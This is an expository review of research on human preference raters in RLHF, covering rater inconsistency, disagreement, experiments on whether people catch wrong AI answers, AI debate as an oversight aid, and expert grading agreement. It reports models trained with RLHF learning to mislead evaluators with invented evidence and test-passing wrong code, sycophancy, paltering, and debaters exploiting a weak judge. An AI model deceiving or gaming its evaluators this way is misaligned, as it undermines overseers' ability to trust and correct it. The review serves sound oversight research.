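Other raters have been steadier. For *PriorProof* (2026), people compared 12 pairs of formal mathematical proofs, each pair three times. Two raters each matched their own majority choice in 35 of 36 judgments, and another in 33. Random choices would match in 27 on average. Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) scored how similar two AI answers were. Their scores were stable when they saw a pair again after a long delay and in reverse order, but they agreed with each other much less, apparently because each applied a steady but different standard. Two raters' scores correlated at 0.69 for the answers' form and 0.45 for their meaning.

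Self-agreement also limits how much agreement to expect between people. If two raters have identical tastes and each repeats a choice only 68% of the time, they will agree with each other only 68% of the time. Much of the disagreement in RLHF data could therefore come from people who want the same things.

### Do ratings express preferences at all?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings may express no real preference. They draw on survey research, particularly a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse found that, on several issues, people who answered the same question months apart gave close to random answers. Ghafouri and colleagues call such responses non-attitudes, meaning that the person has no opinion but answers to be cooperative. They distinguish these from constructed preferences, which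 people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a change of wording can change the answer.

They looked for both in two existing datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk with 21 language models, often about controversial subjects, and rate the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

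Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in the PRISM dataset where one person scored identical replies from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. One participant scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as confusion or inattention, and 1 as a real but unsettled view.

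These cases can't show how common non-attitudes are because, as the researchers acknowledge, they selected them for being inconsistent. The classification also assumes much of what it is meant to show. The researchers reasoned that nobody could have a preference about a greeting, so they counted every inconsistent rating of a greeting as a non-attitude. PRISM's design allows for other explanations of the inconsistency. After the opening turn, participants saw two replies from the same model side by side, and for a greeting the two could easily be identical, so some of the apparent repeats may come from a single screen. The search also didn't require the earlier conversation to match, so it could pair a "thank you" that followed good advice with one that followed bad advice.

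The paper's figures for how often PRISM participants were inconsistent also conflict. The main text reports 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (20%), while an appendix gives 24,138 out of 43,933 (55%) at the same similarity threshold. The larger count may include different replies to the same prompt, which a rater has good reason to score differently.

PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts with similar meanings. They judged three pairs to be the same request in different words. In 281 cases, the same person had scored both versions. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of these cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the other version.

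The reactor prompts are weaker evidence of inconsistency than a pair about finding weaknesses in software. Raters gave one reactor prompt an average of 80 and the other 65, perhaps because the first was about ignoring alarms and the second about maximising power output. One of the researchers decided which pairs were equivalent, and some raters may have seen a real difference that the researchers had discounted. The software prompts had almost the same average, 48 and 49, yet 22% of raters scored the two versions more than 30 points apart.

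According to the paper's abstract, filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points. The appendix supports smaller effects. To measure inconsistency, the researchers sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as child harm and privacy. They calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme and divided this by the variation in random selections of that person's scores. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

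To get majority verdicts, Li and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11 (7.3%). The published 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two. Even 11% is probably high for ordinary data, because the researchers deliberately took 84% of their prompts from the middle of the harm scale, where a small shift in scores can reverse a majority.

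The measure of inconsistency is doubtful because a theme can contain both mild and severe prompts. A rater who carefully distinguishes between them will have widely spread scores and may count as inconsistent. Raters who give 90 to everything involving children will count as consistent, which may partly explain why the "consistent" raters look stricter.

The three-day retest is a more direct check on whether people have preferences, but its 68% rate of repeated choices is consistent with two explanations. People might lean towards one answer in every pair and choose it 80% of the time, in which case they would make the same choice twice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. Or they might have a fixed preference on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, which would also give 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 68%. Every rating carries some information about what people want in the first case, but nearly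 two thirds carry none in the second. To tell which is true, researchers would need at least four ratings of each pair by the same person, because the two explanations predict identical results for two or three.

The evidence so far shows that many preferences are weak, but not that many are absent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses an answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that developers can defensibly train on. Their stronger claim is most plausible for greetings and other exchanges where raters have little reason to prefer one answer. Random inconsistency also matters less for training than wording that pushes most raters in the same direction.

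Developers could check their own raters' consistency by having them rate some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 rating job. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with at least 20 other items between each item and its repeat.

### Item, rater or task format

Raters might disagree about some items no matter how a developer asks the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this with 33 graduate students and 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data (*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, 2025). Each student did two tasks on the same material at different times. In one, they scored single answers from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose between two answers or declared no preference. Two students rated each item.

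The students agreed with each other about equally well in both tasks. Weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for comparisons, so the study doesn't support the common belief that comparisons are more reliable. When Dsouza and Kovatchev converted the scores into preferences, a student's judgments in the two tasks matched 60% of the time. Two students' comparisons matched 59% of the time. Changing the task therefore changed a judgment about as often as changing the student did, though as measured by kappa, students agreed with themselves slightly more (0.50) than with each other (0.40).

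Few items caused large disagreements in both tasks. The overlap was 0.25, where 1 would mean that the same items were ambiguous each time. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the task than on the item. This may be too strong, because with only two raters per item a large disagreement can easily be an accident, and the overlap was still higher than the little over 0.1 expected by chance. They compared human raters with language models, so their study doesn't show how much depends on which people a developer hires.

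Narrower questions seem to help raters. The raters in *Safe RLHF* (2023) agreed 62% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety when they judged these separately. To give an overall preference, each rater has to decide privately how much weight to give safety. In pilot studies by Subasic and colleagues, raters struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable, so the researchers asked a yes-or-no question about each reply instead.

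### Noise or values

Developers have usually treated disagreement between raters as noise. On this view, each answer has one true quality, raters perceive it with random error, and pooling their ratings recovers it. This justifies taking a majority vote or discarding disputed items. For example, the original public release of HelpSteer2, a set of ratings from the chip company NVIDIA, left out samples with high disagreement.

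Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, restored those samples to find out why raters had disagreed. Raters were divided on 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in another dataset, MultiPref, even though the researchers set aside pairs on which raters had only slight preferences or none. They examined samples of the disputed pairs and listed the likely causes, often several for one pair. These were among the most common:

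| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes. Yet the reward models they tested scored one answer above the other by about as much on disputed pairs as on pairs where raters agreed. A chatbot trained this way learns one group's taste as if everyone shared it. But no one can tell from the answers whether a rater's preference for brevity is lasting or momentary, so some of what the table attributes to taste may be inconsistency.

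Others object even to careful averaging. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that methods designed to respect diversity still lose it if they end by selecting one of several acceptable targets. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found no model that suited most people. An American participant shown the most popular model's answer alongside three others had only a 45% chance of choosing it.

It is harder to show that the differences reflect raters' values. Li and colleagues recorded their raters' age, politics and education, and used questionnaires to measure their moral values and empathy. These traits explained 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings by themselves and 6.9% in combination, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation was between prompts, so traits could not have explained much of it. Still, a developer who knew these traits could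 predict little about a rater's judgments.

Raters who share the same values may also disagree because they read the question differently. "Helpful" can mean informative to one person, comforting to another and practical to a third. Each will be consistent in their own reading, so having them rate the same answers again won't reveal the problem. The remedy is to rewrite the instructions. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes of disagreement into the material, the task and the people, and separates systematic from random variation in each.

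The noise view fits items with a checkable answer, such as whether a date is right or a reply follows an explicit instruction. It also fits pairs of nearly identical answers, where raters choosing at random would split about evenly. The values view fits borderline harm, political questions and refusals. For example, one prompt in MultiPref asks for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, and reasonable people can differ on whether a chatbot should help. Length and layout fall in between. Raters' preferences about them may be real, but a developer can let users choose, and following the majority does little harm.

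### Working conditions

Some errors have more to do with how a rater does the job than with the answers or the rater's opinions. One of the four raters in *PriorProof* typically spent about seven seconds on material meant to take 90 to 120. This rater matched their own majority choice in 28 of 36 judgments, barely above the 27 expected from random clicking, and the researchers excluded them. The researchers devised this consistency check only after seeing the results with all four raters, so it is better evidence about this rater than about where to set a cut-off for excluding others.

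A repeat test detects careless clicking but not necessarily the effects of a tight deadline. A rater with too little time to check facts, like the Google rater whose employer halved her time per task, could be perfectly consistent by always choosing the answer that sounds more authoritative, which may well be wrong.

Paying raters by the item gives them a reason to hurry. The students in *RMB* earned money for each judgment they completed, while OpenAI paid the raters in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* by the hour. Agreement was similar, at 70% on helpfulness for the students and 72% or 73% for OpenAI's raters, but the tasks were different. Neither study varied the pay while keeping the answers the same, so the results don't show how much paying by the item reduces accuracy.

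Raters may also receive tasks they aren't equipped to judge. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) had 468 crowdworkers assess 900 chatbot answers, with about five people rating each answer. Agreement between each rater and the average of the others was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.32). When the researchers examined cases where the crowdworkers disagreed with a machine judge, they tended to side with the machine. They suggest that the crowdworkers may have lacked knowledge of the subject or spent too little time. This is plausible, but the researchers had designed the machine judge themselves and didn't test either explanation.

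Some raters have an AI system do their work. Cox reported in 2026 that people training OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for this. The practice is hard to detect from agreement rates and may even raise them, since language models tend to agree with each other more than people do, according to Dsouza and Kovatchev. A developer who rewards agreement could therefore dismiss raters who read the answers and keep those who use AI.

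Distress might also affect ratings, though this is only a hypothesis so far. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under prolonged strain come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If a fifth of ratings came from people in this state, and it raised their chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points, an even split would become 53 to 47 in its favour. Hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't correct this bias, and checks based on agreement could miss it.

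Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose those numbers as an illustration. They have no direct evidence that people who compare AI answers change in this way, and most of what they cite about psychological strain concerns content moderators and people who label harmful material. Their main prediction is that a rater's preference for validating answers grows with exposure to disturbing content. Testing this would require records of what each rater had seen and when, and only the companies that run the work have those records.

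## Experiments on whether people notice wrong AI answers

Researchers have measured how often people are wrong, rather than just inconsistent, by giving them AI answers already known to be right or wrong. The experiments varied the model's training, the label on the answer or the help people got. People often accepted between 30% and 70% of the wrong answers. Most of the questions were hard, and most of the people were in a hurry or outside their own field. Many raters work under those conditions, but the figures are weak evidence about easy ratings.

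### Whether RLHF makes mistakes harder to spot

The best-known of these experiments, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tested whether RLHF makes a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are correct. People judged the output of small language models from before and after this training, on two tasks with known answers.

In the reading task, the model got a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. The researchers hired 35 native English speakers through Upwork as raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The raters had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged roughly 3,700 words (about 5,000 tokens), which would take about 15 minutes to read, so the raters could only search for relevant parts. The answer key came from people who had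 read the passages without a time limit.

In the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could write their own tests and run the program on them. The correct verdict came from a much larger set of tests, 34 per problem on average. In both tasks, raters earned more for correct verdicts, didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and never saw the same question twice.

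Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for RLHF on the reading task. One imitated people's verdicts on arguments about such passages. The other was a general reward model based on the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot had written two or three simple tests and relied on those.

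| Task and reward | Raters' error rate before RLHF | After | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's answers after it was trained, although the share of correct answers barely changed. When the model was trained with the task-specific reward, the raters' error rate rose above the 50% expected from random guessing. They had been only slightly better than chance before the training, which suggests that three minutes was too little time for the task.

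Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes with the trained model, so the rise didn't come from a few gullible people. Laziness doesn't explain it either, because raters used the full three minutes on the reading task in both cases and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

RLHF changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. Before RLHF, the model might begin an argument for a wrong answer by defending one choice and end by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. In one case, about the effects of moving funds to open-access journals, it supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree. Wrong programs written after RLHF could pass all of a rater's three to five tests, whereas those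 written before RLHF typically failed the first. The later programs were also harder to read, so raters had to depend more on their tests.

### How approval can rise without accuracy

Suppose that a model is right 60% of the time, and that raters approve 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Further training then raises the approval of wrong answers to 80% and changes nothing else. For every 100 answers:

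| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that raters approve | 54 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Wrong answers that raters approve | 16 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| All approvals | 70 | 86 |
| Raters' mistakes | 22 | 38 |

Approval has risen from 70% to 86% with no gain in correctness, and the raters' error rate has risen from 22% to 38%. A developer who assumes that raters still approve 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones would conclude that the model is now right 92% of the time, because 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.86. Spot checks may not reveal the problem either, because the developers who do them are also human evaluators, as Wen and colleagues point out.

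Training doesn't always favour making wrong answers more convincing. In the example, correcting a wrong answer raises its chance of approval from 40% to 90%, while making it more convincing raises the chance only to 80%. Persuasion is rewarded more when the model can't work out the right answer, or when whoever gives the reward can't recognise it.

### The dispute over the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll went through the experiment's code and reported that both of those conditions held in the reading task. The training program cut each passage to about a tenth of its length. When they used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, 86% to 88% contained too little to settle the question. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could only score how convincing an argument sounded. When they repeated the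 training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed these problems for the version with the general reward. They switched to a newer model that could take in the whole passage, had it reason before answering, and gave the reward model the passage too. Training now raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but went back to the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance.

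Their rerun covered one of the three versions and involved no human raters. For programming, they only suspect that the training encouraged dense code that people find hard to read, because it cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information deliberately, since people who evaluate AI answers can't check everything either. But the original paper doesn't mention this and presents the training as standard.

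The human results still show that people who were trying to get it right approved many more wrong answers from one version of a model than from another. It is much less clear how often ordinary RLHF produces such a model. In line with the criticism, Wen and colleagues found that when they rewarded actual correctness, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The risk is probably greatest for work that raters can't check in the time they have. Chandna and colleagues accept the general danger, and say that training on feedback from users rather than paid raters has already led to misleading behaviour in real products.

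### Checking an answer that one has already seen

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies to test the expectation that more time and internet access help people catch mistakes. They were concerned about automation bias, which is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. They were also concerned about confirmation bias, the broader tendency to look for, and give more weight to, whatever supports a belief one already holds. Someone who sees an AI answer before checking it is exposed to both.

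In the first study, 192 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, each answered four two-choice questions. The subjects were contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants guessed, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, then answered again. They typically spent about seven minutes questioning it in all. They had read in the instructions that the AI was right most of the time but not always. Its direct answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

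People got 55% right on their own and 71% after talking to the AI. The AI's direct answers were 75% correct, so people would have done better by accepting them. Each person had one question on which the AI's direct answer was wrong, and only 72 of the 192 people got that question right. For 20 of those 72, the AI had switched to the correct answer and argued for it. Forty people, about a fifth of the 192, got there by drawing contradictions out of the AI or by piecing together its statements. This method may not work for long, because a more capable model will contradict itself less, even when it is wrong.

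Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. This made them less inclined to follow the AI, and they did better on the questions where its direct answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the study's main test found no significant benefit. The advantage on questions the AI got wrong came from an analysis that the researchers hadn't planned, so it needs repeating.

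In the second study, 106 British freelancers worked through 48 such questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave an initial probability, read a long answer from GPT-4, adjusted the probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. The version of GPT-4 dates from June 2023 and is now very old. Its answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also got a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

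After their research, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. The effect persisted when the researchers started paying a $15 bonus for each correct verdict. Final accuracy was 74% without the list of questions and 73% with it. Specialists who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help.

One question shows how honest research can have this effect. Participants had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" from two options that differ in a single word. GPT-4's answer explained the whole sentence, including the opening words for "at the funeral", which are the same in both options. Someone who looks up those words will find that GPT-4's explanation of them is correct, and may trust it more without having learned anything about which translation is correct. Recchia and colleagues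 suspect that this happened often, with people becoming more confident whenever they confirmed any of GPT-4's claims.

Research helped people somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones, since their confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong. But when three quarters of the answers are right, people can also appear to improve just by trusting every answer more. A separate group of ten people researched the same questions without seeing AI answers and averaged 73%. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, much more widely than those of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and the best two beat all 106. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but the result suggests that seeing the AI answers moved both good and bad researchers' scores closer to the AI's own.

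Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more hopeful experiment, which Samuel Bowman and colleagues published in 2022. In it, people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model, though they may instead have learned to cross-examine it. Deferring in this way works as long as people know things that the model doesn't, which is less and less often the case. The evidence for this explanation is that, on questions of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to correct answers and 5.6 in those that led to incorrect ones. This evidence is indirect, because harder questions would also lead to longer conversations and more mistakes. On questions about a text, the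 length of the conversation made no difference.

### When people believe that a machine made the judgment

People may defer to an AI because its answer is persuasive or because it comes from an AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, separated these two reasons by changing only the stated source of a mark. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise that had already received 5 out of 10, and asked what mark it deserved. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI system had. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. The work deserved 8 when four answers were correct, which made 5 too harsh, and 2 when only one was correct, which made 5 too lenient.

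When the mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were an average of 1.39 points from the fair one if they thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. That distance was 14% larger under the AI label, or 22% larger after adjustment for differences between the teachers. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

The checklist made the right mark easy to work out, so the experiment measures willingness to overrule a mark more than skill at spotting errors. Even when the mark was labelled as a human's, the average teacher left nearly half of the three-point error in place, so the AI label somewhat increased an existing reluctance. The teachers had little at stake, since the student was hypothetical and the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity.

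Deference to the AI seemed strongest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain. The reason for the effect is also uncertain. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of it to teachers seeing the harsh AI as more competent than a harsh colleague. But they report that teachers rated the AI's ability lower than a colleague's in both the harsh and the lenient case, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

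An AI's mistakes can mislead people even on easy tasks. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people sorted images by their proportions of dark and light cells. They made almost no mistakes except on one type of image, where people advised by a biased AI made more errors than those without its advice. Training in the subject may not protect people. DHInsights reports an experiment by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which doctors used an AI's classification of patients to judge a treatment. The doctors failed to notice when patients recovered just as often without the treatment, and did about as badly as lay people had in an earlier study.

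Some people defer to AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, so seeing them didn't improve performance on average. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people checking facts online also made too little use of the AI's predictions, mainly because they were too sure of their own information. But they put in less effort when the AI was confident. People may rely on the AI mainly when they have no view of their own, which would reconcile these findings with those of Recchia and colleagues, whose participants mostly knew nothing about Lojban or evidence law.

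Telling people that the AI can be wrong has had mixed results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that a warning made non-experts less likely to adopt an AI's bias in a simulated medical task. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study also knew that their AI could be wrong, but they still became more confident in its mistakes. In an article from Monash Business School, Megalokonomou argues that people need to see how and when their own judgment is likely to fail, and to practise overruling an AI.

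### Length, style and flattery

Surface features can also hide a mistake. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or wordy. They also describe a model that learned to write longer, lower-quality answers after training with a reward model based on votes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. In their own programming task, the style of the code mattered because raters who couldn't follow a program relied on tests that it passed.

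Sharma and colleagues showed in 2023 that training a model to be helpful could make it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Wen and colleagues note that in the part of that research with human subjects, the model was explicitly told to deceive them. The results therefore show that people can be fooled by such answers, but not how often an ordinary chatbot's flattery makes them miss an error.

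*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF on several kinds of misleading language. After RLHF, the share of answers that received the top satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. In a test about marketplace products, the trained models also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. These results don't prove that the misleading language caused the higher ratings, because the trained models may also have improved in other ways.

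Layout is harder to assess. Raters often disagree about it, but preferring bullet points is a mistake only if it leads them to approve a wrong answer. To measure this, researchers would have to show one group a wrong answer with headings and lists, show another group the same answer without them, and compare the approval rates. Preferring longer answers isn't always a mistake either, since they may contain more useful information.

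### Debate as a remedy

The main proposal for helping people judge answers beyond their own knowledge is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues introduced in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person decides which is right. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so a judge who couldn't find the answer alone can still recognise the better case. Experiments usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that is assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

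*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared AI debate with a single AI adviser on factual claims about COVID-19. The 68 judges included equal numbers of people with mainstream and sceptical views. They could question the AI systems, which were both versions of GPT-4o, over three rounds. Judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with debate and fell from 61% to 60% with the single adviser. Sceptics gained about as much from debate as the others did, but the single adviser helped them too, and for them the difference between the two methods wasn't statistically significant.

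A single adviser persuaded judges more often when it was right, but still succeeded about half the time when it was wrong. Of the judges who started with the right answer and faced a wrong adviser, only 49% still held that answer at the end. Of those who started with the wrong answer and faced a right adviser, 75% switched to the right one.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser.

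The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. This group began below chance, so random guessing would have raised its score to 50%. The percentages correspond to 92 judges, which gives the final 57.6% a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 68%. Debate evidently weakened some false beliefs, but the judges still got more than 40% of the questions wrong.

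Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. A developer could act only on confident verdicts, but would have to discard most of the others. Combining judges also helped, with groups reaching 65% accuracy when Carro and colleagues weighted votes by confidence. Letting the judges discuss the debate among themselves added nothing, and results were mixed when weaker AI models were the judges.

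In Carro and colleagues' summary of past experiments on debate, short debates about a text didn't help when the judges couldn't consult all of it, but later experiments succeeded when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Without such an advantage, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer directly, and one study found that it helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. These results are encouraging for work in which a model knows more than its evaluator, but less so for questions that neither can answer.

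The usual comparison also makes debate look better than it should, because it is with an adviser that is wrong half the time, which is worse than most real models. Recchia and colleagues argue that any aid should instead be compared with how well people do when they are just shown the model's preferred answer. As of 2025, they knew of no published experiment in which human judges using a modern model had done better than that. Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues made this comparison.

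Debate might also stop working once developers train models to win. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment that rewarded debaters for convincing a weaker AI judge. Accuracy on math problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

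## How far specialists agree when they grade expert work

When specialists judge which of two pieces of professional work is better, they agree about 70% of the time, no more often than ordinary raters comparing chatbot answers. They agree much more often when someone has broken the decision into narrow factual checks. The wording of the question seems to affect agreement at least as much as who answers it.

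### Professionals judging work from their own occupation

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested AI models on real work from 44 occupations. The experts it recruited had at least four years' experience in their occupation, and 14 on average, and had passed an interview, a background check and a quiz. They supplied tasks that would take a professional about seven hours, along with finished work to compare with the models'. Other experts from the same occupation read each request and its reference files, then ranked two or more pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour.

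In GDPval, two experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time, counting half an agreement when one declared a tie and the other picked a winner. That is within the usual range for lay raters, but those raters judged different and usually simpler material, and none tried the GDPval comparisons. Experts may also be right more often than lay raters who agree equally often.

Agreement was highest for the weakest models, partly because graders agree more often by chance when one side usually wins. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work to the professional's in only 12.5% of comparisons. Ignoring ties, two graders who each picked GPT-4o at random 12.5% of the time would agree 78% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't correct for chance. They argued that kappa and similar statistics are less suited to scores with three steps (win, tie and loss), but Krippendorff's alpha can handle such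 scores. If a model and the professional each win half the time and there are no ties, 71% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42.

The experts may sometimes have guessed which work came from a machine, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. An expert who distrusts AI could have marked such work down, and two experts who shared that distrust would then have agreed more often.

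Patwardhan and colleagues also asked new experts to rate how serious GPT-5's failures were on tasks where an earlier grader had preferred the professional's work. In 23% of these ratings, the new expert preferred GPT-5's work. In about 29%, the expert considered it bad or catastrophic, and in most of the rest, acceptable but weaker. The true rate of disagreement may be higher than 23%, because the option for preferring GPT-5's work was worded as disagreement with the original grader. The new experts therefore knew the earlier verdict and may have hesitated to contradict it, as the Greek teachers in Goulas and colleagues' experiment were reluctant to overrule even a clearly wrong mark.

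### What 71% agreement does to a win rate

GDPval's main result is how often a model's work matches or beats the professional's. The best score in the original tests was 47.6%, for Claude Opus 4.1, a model that newer ones have since overtaken. To see how grading mistakes affect such a score, suppose that one piece of work is always really better, that there are no ties, and that experts make mistakes independently. By the formula that converts agreement into accuracy, each expert then picks the better piece 82% of the time. If the model's work is really better on a share w of tasks, its measured win rate is

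measured win rate = 0.82w + 0.18(1 − w)

| Tasks on which the model's work is really better | Measured win rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18% |
| 25% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 66% |
| 100% | 82% |

Graders' mistakes pull every win rate towards 50%. A score that is already near 50%, like Claude's, hardly changes, but the gap between two models shrinks by about a third, and a model that outdid the professional every time would score only 82%. Collecting more votes makes the win rate more precise but doesn't remove this pull, because the new votes contain the same share of mistakes. Taking the majority verdict of three experts on each comparison would raise the highest possible score to a little over 90%.

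Real experts don't make mistakes at a constant rate. GPT-4o's 12.5% win rate is below the 18% that the table gives for a model whose work is never better. This is partly because ties don't count as wins, but experts probably also recognise clearly inferior work more reliably than the formula assumes. If so, their mistakes are concentrated in close comparisons, which matter most when a buyer is choosing between two good models.

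OpenAI also built an automated grader on GPT-5 because expert grading is slow and expensive. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts' 71% agreement with each other. On the same assumptions, it picks the better piece about 74% of the time, about eight points less often than an expert does. A judge that was always right would agree with an individual expert 82% of the time, so a machine judge could score higher than the experts' 71%. The automated grader did worse on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect with evidence that models favour their own answers. They also left out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't mark them reliably, and they still recommend human experts.

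### Mathematical proofs

Mathematicians might agree more than marketing managers do, because a proof is either valid or not. In *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) collected research-level problems from mathematicians, who then graded AI models' solutions to their own problems. The main grade runs from 0 for no progress to 3 for a complete solution. Graders also mark whether the solution has various faults and merits, and they learn which model wrote it only after grading it.

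To check the grades, several mathematicians independently marked solutions to 18 of the questions, which gave 144 pairs of judgments. The two main grades were identical in 56.2% of pairs, for a kappa of 0.40. They were within one point in 89.6% of pairs, but graders choosing at random on a four-point scale would be that close 62.5% of the time. In the remaining pairs, the grades differed by at least two points, which could mean that one mathematician saw no progress where the other saw major progress.

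Agreement on the more specific questions varied widely:

| Question about the solution | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Is the end result correct? | 93.7% |
| Does it show understanding of the problem? | 81.5% |
| Does it make useful progress? | 75.9% |
| Does it cite invented facts? | 74.4% |
| Does it contain a conceptual error? | 74.0% |
| Does it contain a calculation error? | 70.4% |
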